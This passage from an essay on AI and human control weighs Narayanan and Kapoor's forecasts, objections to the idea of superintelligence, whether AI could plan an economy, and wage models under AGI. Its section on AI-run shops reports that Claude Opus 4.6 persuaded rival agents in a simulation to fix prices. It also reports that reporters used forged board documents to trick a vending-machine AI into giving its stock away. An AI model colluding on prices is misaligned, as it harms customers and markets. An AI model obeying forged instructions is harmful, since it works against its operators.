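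Narayanan predicts that people will stay in charge, and he also thinks they should. He considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people to be dystopian, even if the systems are aligned, because of the harm it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He wants laws to prevent it and expects the politics to be hard.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

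The 2025 guide mostly clarified the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor described their central claim as modest. They argued that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it rather than when researchers develop it, so societies have many chances to intervene. They also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. They had attributed this impression to a cognitive bias, but came to think it had a real cause. People bought their first computers after years of falling prices and some practice at work, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and they have to decide immediately whether to use it.

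A larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to it, and they expected their framework to hold even if it happened, though they admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was taking seriously the companies aiming for it. In the first argument of his talk, he described the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

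He still didn't expect such a breakthrough to put everyone out of work, because the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. He also agreed that artificial general intelligence had arrived in one sense. He thought existing models could already transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if progress in the laboratory stopped.

### Objections to the idea of superintelligence

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that the label reduces human intelligence to performance on tasks and hides what people value about being human. She thinks this way of talking is already devaluing human agency.

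Vallor's argument doesn't help much in forecasting displacement. A council that wants a cheaper budget doesn't need an AI that feels anything, and an insurer can replace a claims adjuster with a system that is, in her phrase, "dark inside". Her argument matters more for the standing of human judgement. A nurse who has sat with a dying patient may know something about whether to continue treatment that no score measures. If the hospital defines intelligence as accuracy at predicting survival, it excludes that knowledge from the start. Someone could accept that AI outperforms people at every measurable task and still deny that this entitles it to more respect or more say in decisions.

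James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in who benefits from the idea. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he notes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. If the technology is inevitable and dangerous, its makers can present themselves as indispensable guardians who need vast investment and little regulation. Rivalry with China makes any pause look reckless. The prediction also attracts money and researchers, which makes it more likely to come true.

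Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, politicians neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who take orders from an algorithm and moderators who watch violent videos to train filters. He proposes two changes that don't depend on knowing when superintelligence will arrive. Workers would help decide how software manages them, and citizens' assemblies would have real authority over uses such as facial recognition.

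Some of the language of 2026 fits O'Sullivan's account. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. But a self-serving prediction can still be true. An oil company has a motive to forecast rising demand for oil, and demand may rise anyway. O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI has begun proving major theorems.

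His objection is stronger against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Some people defend handing authority to AI, or resign themselves to it, because they think nobody can prevent superintelligence. But if its arrival depends on funding and law, that premise is a political judgement that voters could reject. AI companies' promises to keep people in control deserve the same suspicion.

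### How the view looks after 2026

In July 2026, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. That assessment has held up poorly. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Narayanan had argued that AI is good at tasks with checkable results and that creativity is not one of them. But a proof can be routine to check and still take great creativity to find, so his distinction leaves less work beyond AI's reach than he supposed. Mathematics, at least, now looks more like chess, where AI far outperforms people, than like weather forecasting, where unpredictability limits how well anyone can do.

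The 2025 judgement that researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI also looks wrong, because AI now does much of the coding and research at the leading laboratories. It has not yet replaced a whole research community, however. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research (the essay is listed in *At a glance*, a list of their work). Their claim about creativity dated quickly, so it would be unwise to rely on this one for long.

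AI's performance on proofs and programs doesn't test the predictions about elections and persuasion. To refute those predictions, AI systems would have to compete repeatedly against trained teams on the same questions and win by a clear margin.

The expectation of slow institutional change has held up much better. According to the Census Bureau figures, most American businesses were still not using AI in August 2026, although the systems could already do expert work in many fields. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* also expected significant friction in getting the best models into use in armies, governments and companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a new breakthrough should not count against them, because their timetable depends on institutions rather than on what models can do. That is fair, but rapid change in institutions would then count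 heavily against them.

Rivalry between states is the most likely cause of such a change. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, a host asked whether the race with China might override the usual constraints on new technology. Narayanan agreed that this was a concern. A general who believes the other side has automated its command may not wait for a trial to finish, as a hospital regulator can.

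### When people expect AI to outperform professionals

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

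These dates are later than much talk about AI would suggest, partly because the milestone requires AI to overtake the best people in every occupation, so a single exception would delay it. The question also asked the panel to assume that AI would reach the milestone this century. The panel answered months before the autumn's results in mathematics, which might have made some of the dates earlier.

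Anthropic asked a much narrower question in surveys that it ran in August and published in October as *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, which may make them better judges. But they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress, so O'Sullivan would not be surprised by their answer. Even if AI makes one great discovery by 2030, it could still take decades to outperform the best lawyers, teachers and civil servants.

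Both surveys asked what AI will be capable of, not when institutions would let it take over. If AI reached the institute's milestone in 2050, and adaptation began only then and took 40 years, as it did in factories, the reorganisation would last until 2090. It would probably finish sooner, because organisations have already started adapting to weaker systems.

### Delay and prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor's account still allows for a great deal of displacement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets their view as being that AI will gradually become able to substitute for people in much of what they do over the next few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word if so. Narayanan expects people to keep directing AI for the foreseeable future, but concedes that this might become impossible in the distant future. In their original essay,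 Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what will follow the world they describe.

Slow adoption would delay displacement but would not by itself prevent it. If institutions each year handed over to AI 3% of the decisions that people still made, and never took any back, people would make about 74% of the decisions they make now after ten years, but only about 22% after 50. The delay would be valuable because it would give voters time to write laws while they still had the power to pass them.

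A limit on AI's abilities might prevent this displacement, but only if it kept AI less capable than people. If no AI can forecast elections better than a good human team, one that equals the team at a hundredth of the price will still take most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error shows at most that AI can't be much better than people at some tasks. To keep those tasks on merit, people would need to remain better than AI, or at least cheaper.

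If AI matched human judgement, people would keep control of decisions only by continuing to choose to. A country could, for example, require human judges in criminal trials however good the software became. If a legislature passed such a law in 2030, its successors would still need to keep it in 2060, when human judges would be slower and more expensive than the software, and possibly worse.

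## Whether an AI could plan an economy better than markets do

In a market economy, millions of people and firms decide separately what to make, buy and sell, and prices coordinate their decisions. Under central planning, one authority decides for everyone. The Soviet Union used central planning for about sixty years and never eliminated shortages. The cause may have been central planning itself or only the limits of its human planners, who worked with paper and, later, slow computers. If a superintelligence could plan an economy well, society would need much less of the human judgement now used to run businesses.

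### The calculation debate

Economists have argued about whether planning can work better than markets since the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises accepted that people in a socialist state would still swap consumer goods. If everyone received tobacco coupons, smokers would trade them, and a rate such as five cigarettes to a cigar would emerge. But the state would own every machine and tonne of steel, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

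Suppose planners can build a sound bridge either from steel or from concrete with twice as many workers. To know which is cheaper, they need to know what else the steel, the concrete and the workers could have produced. A builder in a market economy can compare the total price of each design, but the planners have only tonnes of material and hours of labour, which they can't add together.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. State firms would take the official prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until making one more unit cost as much as it sold for. If factories ordered 12 million tonnes of steel at the official price and the mills offered only 10 million, the planning board would raise the price until supply matched demand. The board could spot shortages and surpluses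 just by watching its warehouses. Many economists thought Lange had won, including the American Robert Heilbroner, who conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the trouble with central planning is that much of what matters in an economy is known only to the person on the spot, and it changes constantly. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Planners' statistics lump such details together and lose them. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

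In a 1967 essay on the computer and the market, Lange returned to the argument and said that planners could now solve the equations for prices on an electronic computer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before electronics, and a poor one, because its search for the right prices puts people through booms and slumps. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against what consumers bought.

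Hayek objected that no planner has the equations needed to plan an economy, and a faster computer doesn't supply them. The essay answers a different objection, about solving the equations. An AI planner would have to compute the plan, learn what people know and want, give them reasons to report truthfully, and have a goal to maximise. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

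### Computing the plan

The standard method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. The planner gives each good a weight, adds up the weighted quantities, and looks for the largest total that the available labour, materials and machines allow. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out how long this would take for a whole economy. According to Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the best guarantee for the methods then in use was a number of steps proportional to

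(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. As long as constraints don't outnumber goods, the work grows roughly as n^3.5.

By one count, the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. Twelve million to the power of 3.5 is about 6 × 10^24. The largest scientific supercomputers do roughly 10^18 operations a second, so one of them would need 6 million seconds, or about 70 days.

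The 70-day estimate leaves out the rest of the formula. If there are as many constraints as goods, m + n is twice n, and the work is 2.8 times greater. Requiring accuracy to one part in a million multiplies the work by about another 14. Together, these factors raise the estimate to roughly seven and a half years, which still leaves out a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

But the formula gives a worst case, and real problems are usually much easier. Most goods have no direct connection with one another (a bakery needs flour and ovens but no ball bearings), and software can exploit this. Shalizi noted that a good commercial program of the time solved problems with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song also improved the worst-case guarantee by publishing a method whose number of steps grows only as about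 n^2.37, though its overheads make it impractical.

Geography makes the problem much bigger. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and because computing time grows as n^3.5, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long. The worst-case figure of 70 days becomes 6 billion years. Shalizi instead generously assumed that desktop software could solve the smaller problem in one second, which gives about a thousand years for the larger one. A supercomputer ten million times faster than the desktop would cut this to about an hour, or to about a week if the smaller problem took the desktop three minutes rather than one second.

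The estimated time therefore ranges from an hour to longer than the Earth has existed, depending on how much easier a real economy is to plan than the worst case. The obvious shortcuts don't help much. Accepting an error of one in a thousand, rather than one in a million, only halves the work. Planners could set prices and let firms choose quantities, but nobody knows a way to find the best prices that is easier than finding the best plan. They could also split the economy into pieces and solve each separately, but each piece would then behave much like a firm, and the pieces would need something like a market to coordinate their plans.

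The linear model also assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy costs as much to make as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. No general method solves large problems with such fixed costs quickly. The plan must also specify a date as well as a place for perishable goods, and the count of 12 million goods ignores differences in quality and perhaps all services.

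Markets don't handle fixed costs perfectly either, since fixed costs tend to produce monopolies. A plan can therefore beat a market without being the best possible one, as long as it wastes less. A superintelligence might find structure in the economy that no human mathematician has noticed, and settle for a good plan where the best is out of reach. Intelligence would help more with computing than with any of the planner's other tasks.

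### Learning what people know and want

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most careful recent case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. By learning from sensors, transcripts and sales records, such AI would turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy. It would also let the head office take in far more of that data than any group of managers could. Both changes would make central decision-making more efficient.

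Their model can be read as a chain of N cafés whose head office can keep track of only K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working without the head office could still realise a share α of what the effort would be worth with its help. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, its head office can follow 20 of them, and the managers could realise half the value alone. In the model, centralising is guaranteed to be worthwhile only if coordination makes their effort more than 7.5 times as valuable. If AI lets the head office follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

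Retail has already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. A co-founder said managers were there to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating each store's orders automatically. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

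But Walmart plans inside a market. It buys at market prices and learns from its rivals when its own prices are too high. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. Goldfarb also points out that AI can spread knowledge from the centre to local businesses. A franchise's head office knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, but a café owner with a good AI might no longer need that office. Whether AI centralises an economy would then depend on how widely available it is. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, was less hopeful, because a few very large companies were building the leading models and much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same one.

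Economists who follow Mises and Hayek make a deeper objection. Boettke and colleagues argue that much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning that its owner can't put it into words. A good cyclist can't explain how to balance, and an experienced merchant may not be able to say why a deal looks wrong. They conclude that such knowledge can't be fed into a computer. This argument was more convincing before machine learning. Today's AI systems learned to recognise faces and write jokes from examples, without being given explicit rules. Records of merchants' decisions may also contain enough information for an AI to learn to recognise a bad deal.

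A better argument against AI planning concerns knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In 1985 no database contained the demand for smartphones, because nobody had offered one for sale. Boettke and Candela conclude in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that planners who compute with existing data miss the knowledge that emerges only when people trade. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) applies this to large AI models, which learn economic patterns from data that markets produced. A planner that abolished those markets would have to rely on increasingly outdated data.

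An AI planner could run its own experiments, though. It could open fifty trial shops, sell something new in each, and expand the ones that attracted customers. To judge whether a trial was worth the steel and labour it used, the planner would need to know what these were worth in other uses. This is Mises's problem again, but the computed plan might solve it. A harder problem is that a single planner has a single opinion. An inventor with a strange idea can approach a hundred investors and needs only one to agree. A wise planner might set aside resources for ideas it expected to fail, but it would still decide which of those ideas received them.

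Boettke and colleagues also argue that firms will have AI too, and that together they will always use more knowledge than a single planner. This holds only if the planner can't get access to what the firms know, which is disputed. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the idea that the Austrian economists have settled the matter, and think advances in computing do affect whether planning is feasible. Neither side has a test to support its position, at least on discovery.

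The planner also has to learn what people want. Spyridon Samothrakis, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, argued in 2021 that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that ordinary machine learning can forecast demand for them. The reply is that people want different things from shelter. One family might give up a bedroom for a garden, while another might give up both to live near a grandparent. Karadimas (2023) also doubts that AI can acquire this local knowledge, because people's preferences often differ from economists' standard measures.

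Most modern proposals therefore keep a market for consumer goods. In a 1990s scheme by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, people spend certificates for hours worked, and computers calculate the labour each product takes. Boettke and colleagues object that the labour needed for one more loaf depends on how many loaves the bakeries are already making, so an hour is not a fixed unit of value. But if loaves sell for more hours than they take to bake, planners can bake more until the gap closes. This is Lange's trial and error with faster calculation. It seems workable for bread, but it's much less clear how it would guide investment in something nobody has made yet.

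Even if a planner learned everything people know, people might gradually come to know less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to what everyone knows by learning about their own situation. If an AI tells each farmer what to plant, farmers have less reason to study their soil, and shared knowledge about soil stops growing. According to the summary in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), useful general knowledge could even disappear over time. A superintelligence might replace it by doing the studying itself, but an AI that depended on human knowledge would be reducing the knowledge it needed.

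### AI-run shops and markets

Companies have begun to let AI agents run small businesses. In spring 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop made no profit, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call some of Claude's choices comically bad.

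The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The agents running it were still easily misled. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

AI models have progressed faster in simulations. Andon Labs, which helped run Project Vend, gives models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. In a version with several competing machines, it also persuaded its rivals to fix prices. If AI traders did this in a real economy, prices would stop reflecting how scarce things were, and markets would lose some of the advantage Hayek claimed for them.

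In November 2025, Microsoft researchers found another weakness using Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they built in which AI agents shopped for customers. The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more by responding quickly than by making a better offer.

These trials are small, and the models in them are already out of date. They also test whether an AI can run a shop within a market, not whether it can plan an economy. An AI manager that succeeds by reading prices and watching sales is doing what Hayek thought people on the spot should do. If AI agents became excellent shopkeepers, markets could go on working with hardly any human traders, and human judgement would lose its place in business even though no one had planned the economy.

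### Getting people to report truthfully

A planner that relies on reports will receive some false ones. A factory manager who admits to spare capacity gets a higher target next year, so he has a reason to hide it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* points out that Soviet managers also had good reason to produce ten million defective items rather than slightly fewer excellent ones, though it treats the allocation of goods as the bigger problem. Shalizi says there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with" people lying to planners.

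That is slightly too pessimistic, because economists have designed rules that remove the incentive to lie. Suppose two factories want the same turbine, which is worth £9 million to one and £7 million to the other. If the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid, neither gains by lying. If the first factory bid £8 million instead of £9 million, it would still pay £7 million, but it would risk losing the turbine if the other bid more than expected.

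But some limits would remain however intelligent the planner was. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade while keeping participation voluntary and using no outside money. This holds even if the designer of the rules has unlimited computing power. A planner could escape the limit by forcing people to take part, which would reduce their freedom, or by subsidising trades, which would cost money. Markets face the same limit, so the theorem gives them no advantage over a planner.

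The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard published in its final form in 2022, was an early attempt to let AI design economic rules. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, built houses and paid income tax, while another AI set the tax rates. Both sides learned by trial and error. In the first version, from 2020, the AI's taxes scored 16% higher than those from a leading formula in economic theory on a combined measure of equality and productivity. The workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. The AI could allow for this because it observed them over millions of simulated periods, which a government cannot do with real citizens.

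A superintelligence might not need to ask managers what their factories can produce, because it could count the lorries leaving and measure the electricity used. It could also replace the managers with aligned AI systems, which would have no career to protect and no reason to hide spare capacity. This would solve much of the Soviet problem inside firms, but customers and citizens could still mislead the planner. In late 2025, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* used forged board documents to persuade the AI running a vending machine in their newsroom to give everything away, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A cleverer system would spot the forgery, but someone who exaggerates back pain to get a better flat is harder to catch without watching everyone all the time.

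Better surveillance doesn't give people a reason to make an effort, either. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who owns the ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because the manager could still earn money from that knowledge if the deal with the head office fell through. Central ownership removes that incentive. An AI that didn't need the manager's effort could ignore the loss, but the effect on the manager's wages is a separate question.

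### Choosing what to maximise

Planning works inside firms partly because a firm can maximise its profit. Shalizi argues that profit makes no sense as a goal for a whole economy, because money is a claim on other people's goods and a country gains nothing by maximising its claims on itself. The planners also set the prices, so they could make the profit almost any figure they liked.

They therefore have to decide directly how many towels a nappy is worth. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, for instance three nappies for every towel, and producing as many such sets as possible, but somebody still had to choose the proportions. The AI Economist made the same kind of choice by making equality and productivity together the goal of its system. A different weighting would have produced different taxes, and the simulation could not have shown that weighting to be wrong.

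In markets, too, some people's wants count for more than others', because wants are weighted by the money people can spend. A rich person's wish for a second yacht can count for more than a poor family's need for medicine. Shalizi is as critical of this as of planning. But a planner has to state its weights, or at least write them into a program, whereas nobody has to defend the weights that result from a market.

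Voting may not settle the weights, even though it seems the natural way to choose them. Suppose three equal groups rank housing, hospitals and railways. The first puts them in that order, the second prefers hospitals, then railways, then housing, and the third prefers railways, then housing, then hospitals. Two groups out of three prefer housing to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to railways, and two prefer railways to housing. Whatever the planner builds, a majority would rather have something else, even if the planner knows every citizen's ranking perfectly.

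### Inferring the aim from people's preferences

A defender of AI planning can reply that nobody needs to choose the aim, because the AI could work out what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over, and then maximise that. It could learn far more than election results show, including how much each person cares about an issue and that someone who votes for lower taxes also expects a working ambulance service. This might work very well for many goods. Almost everyone wants clean water and safe bridges, and a clever planner could find arrangements that made everybody better off than any plan people had thought of.

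The difficulty starts when people's considered preferences conflict. Suppose the AI can measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well a plan satisfies what people would want on reflection. Plan A scores 9, 9 and 2 for three groups of equal size, while Plan B scores 6 for each group. Plan A has the higher total, 20 against 18, but Plan B is much better for the group that does worst. Even with complete information about the groups, the AI can't choose between the plans until someone decides whether to maximise the total or protect the worst off.

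The AI could ask which rule people would prefer on reflection. The first two groups might favour the total and the third might favour protection, in which case the AI would need another rule to settle the disagreement. The scale itself also relies on a judgement that a 9 for one person means the same as a 9 for another. People's choices show how each person ranks the options, but they don't show whose wish is stronger.

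The planner would also have to decide what counts as thinking a question over. Someone might favour a lower speed limit after a week of reading accident reports and oppose it after a week of driving to see a sick parent, and both views would be informed. The plan itself changes what people want. Lange noted in 1967 that the television industry created the demand for televisions rather than responding to it. An AI planning for 2060 would be choosing among futures in which people want different things. Each future might suit the people living in it, and the AI could satisfy them most easily by teaching them to want what is cheap to make.

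If people would agree about nearly everything after enough thought, the AI could act on that agreement. They might, but nobody has shown it, and some disagreements have survived centuries of thought by clever people. A superintelligence might also argue people into agreement, and it would then be hard to tell whether it had found their considered preferences or produced them.

An AI can show people what they would have to give up for each aim and rule out plans that are worse for everyone, but where people's interests conflict, the choice of aim is a political decision. Estlund and Brennan disagree about who has the right to make it. No parliament could settle every detail of that choice. Its members would need almost 23 years without a break to spend one minute on how much weight to give each of 12 million goods. They would have to vote on something much broader, such as 5% more for health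 care, and leave the AI to divide the increase between hip replacements and care for premature babies. Shalizi points out that filling in such details takes value judgements too. The AI could bring the most contested ones back for a vote, but it would first have to judge which those were.

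## Whether human work keeps its economic value and political weight

Whether a planner or a market ran an automated economy, people would still need an income, and most working-age adults get theirs from a job. Many fear that people would have nothing to do if AI were better than them at everything. Economists' standard answer is comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to David Ricardo's 1817 account of trade. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still sell whatever it is least bad at. In the same way, people could remain employable alongside a superintelligence, but their pay could still fall.

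### Why there could be work but little pay

Suppose an hour on an AI chip can produce either $100 worth of research or ten routine reports. Each report the chip writes then costs $10 in lost research. A person who writes one report an hour is much slower than the chip, but an employer will still pay them up to $10 an hour, because hiring them frees the chip for research. There is work for people as long as chips are scarce enough that using them for routine tasks takes time away from more valuable ones.

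That $10 is also the most the person can earn. If they asked for $12, the employer would use the chip. Now suppose manufacturers make so many chips that the best research projects already have all they need, and another chip-hour is worth only $5. Automating a report then costs 50 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that to write one, even though the person is as good at the job as before and still has a comparative advantage in it. Better software would lower the limit too. If a chip-hour were still worth $100 but could produce 100 reports instead of ten, the most a person could earn would be $1 an hour.

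A wage of fifty cents an hour might be less terrible than it sounds, because AI would also make many things cheaper. If every price fell to a twentieth of its old level, the worker would be as well off as on $10 an hour before. But rents might not fall that far, since data centres and solar farms need land too. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was eventually worth less than their feed. A legal minimum wage of $7 an hour wouldn't solve the problem, because the employer would use the chip instead and the worker would have no job.

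### Korinek and Suh's model

Whether wages would fall like this depends on how much work machines can take over and how fast. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines become able to do increasingly hard tasks, and once they can do a task, a unit of capital does it as well as a unit of labour. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest, just as a restaurant with ten cooks and no waiter serves few meals.

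At first, automation raises wages. In an economy with 11 tasks, ten machines and one worker, when machines can do five of the tasks, each of those gets two machines, while the worker has to cover the other six, so labour is scarce. When machines can do ten tasks, every task has either one machine or one worker, and the worker is worth no more than a machine. The wage therefore collapses while there is still a task that only a person can do. In one version of the model with these proportions, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85%. Workers could not tell from their rising pay that a collapse was close.

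Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with a labour share (the share of national income paid to people for their work) of 66%. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages grow by roughly 2% a year indefinitely. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Wages collapse before that point, after about three years in the faster scenario, and the labour share falls towards zero while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. In the last scenario, automation is rapid at first and then slows as the harder tasks remain. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, because by then investors have built so many machines that labour is scarce again.

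These results depend on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, wages can grow for ever, provided the stock of tasks that only people can do shrinks slowly enough. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the limit on that shrinkage is 18% a year. Human brains are finite, so judging by ability alone, a maximum seems more likely. But a society could keep some tasks for people by law or custom, whatever machines could do.

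Scarce natural resources can also limit wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In this model, wages therefore keep rising only if people never run out of tasks and nothing else becomes seriously scarce.

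### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs to keep growing (such as producing food and energy), and supplementary work (such as hospitality). Restrepo suggests that academic economics may also be supplementary.

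AI ends up working in every bottleneck, even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that it would leave some of them to people. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people grew all the food. Energy production would rise with the number of chips while food production stayed the same, and growth would soon stall unless AI started farming as well. Once AI works in every bottleneck, people merely add to what it produces, so their work is worth the computing power it saves.

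Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace everything people do, and each unit is worth $1. People earn $100 between them. If the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power, total output is $200 and labour's share of it is 50%. With 9,900 units, people still earn $100, but output is $10,000 and labour's share is 1%. The share could eventually become far smaller. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

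In this model, the value of a chip-hour declines at first and then levels off above zero, because there is always more bottleneck work for another chip to do. Restrepo also shows that people as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People who wanted to farm in the old way would need land, and they might have to outbid a data centre for it. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

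Korinek and Suh's result for wages is much gloomier, partly because their workers begin with plenty of machines that can't replace them, which makes labour scarce and well paid. With their starting values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the beginning to about 0.5 after the collapse. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, and the model contains no other machines. Most workers today look more like Korinek and Suh's, because they use a lot of equipment that makes them more productive without replacing them. Restrepo's reassurance about wages may therefore not apply to them.

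In both models, the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything. *Moravec’s Paradox and Restrepo’s Model* (2025) changes only the assumption that machines can do everything. Moravec’s paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can be very hard for machines. If some essential physical tasks stay beyond machines, or need enormous amounts of computing power, the labour share settles above zero.

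Customers may also want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts that this will protect many jobs, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. That is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so where customers are paying partly for the person. A congregation may want a human priest even if a machine could write better sermons. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But these jobs would have to make up a large part of the economy, and the priesthood employs few people.

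### Young workers in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general collapse in employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of a fixed set of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of the tasks involved AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%.

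Since 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The number in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. The firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

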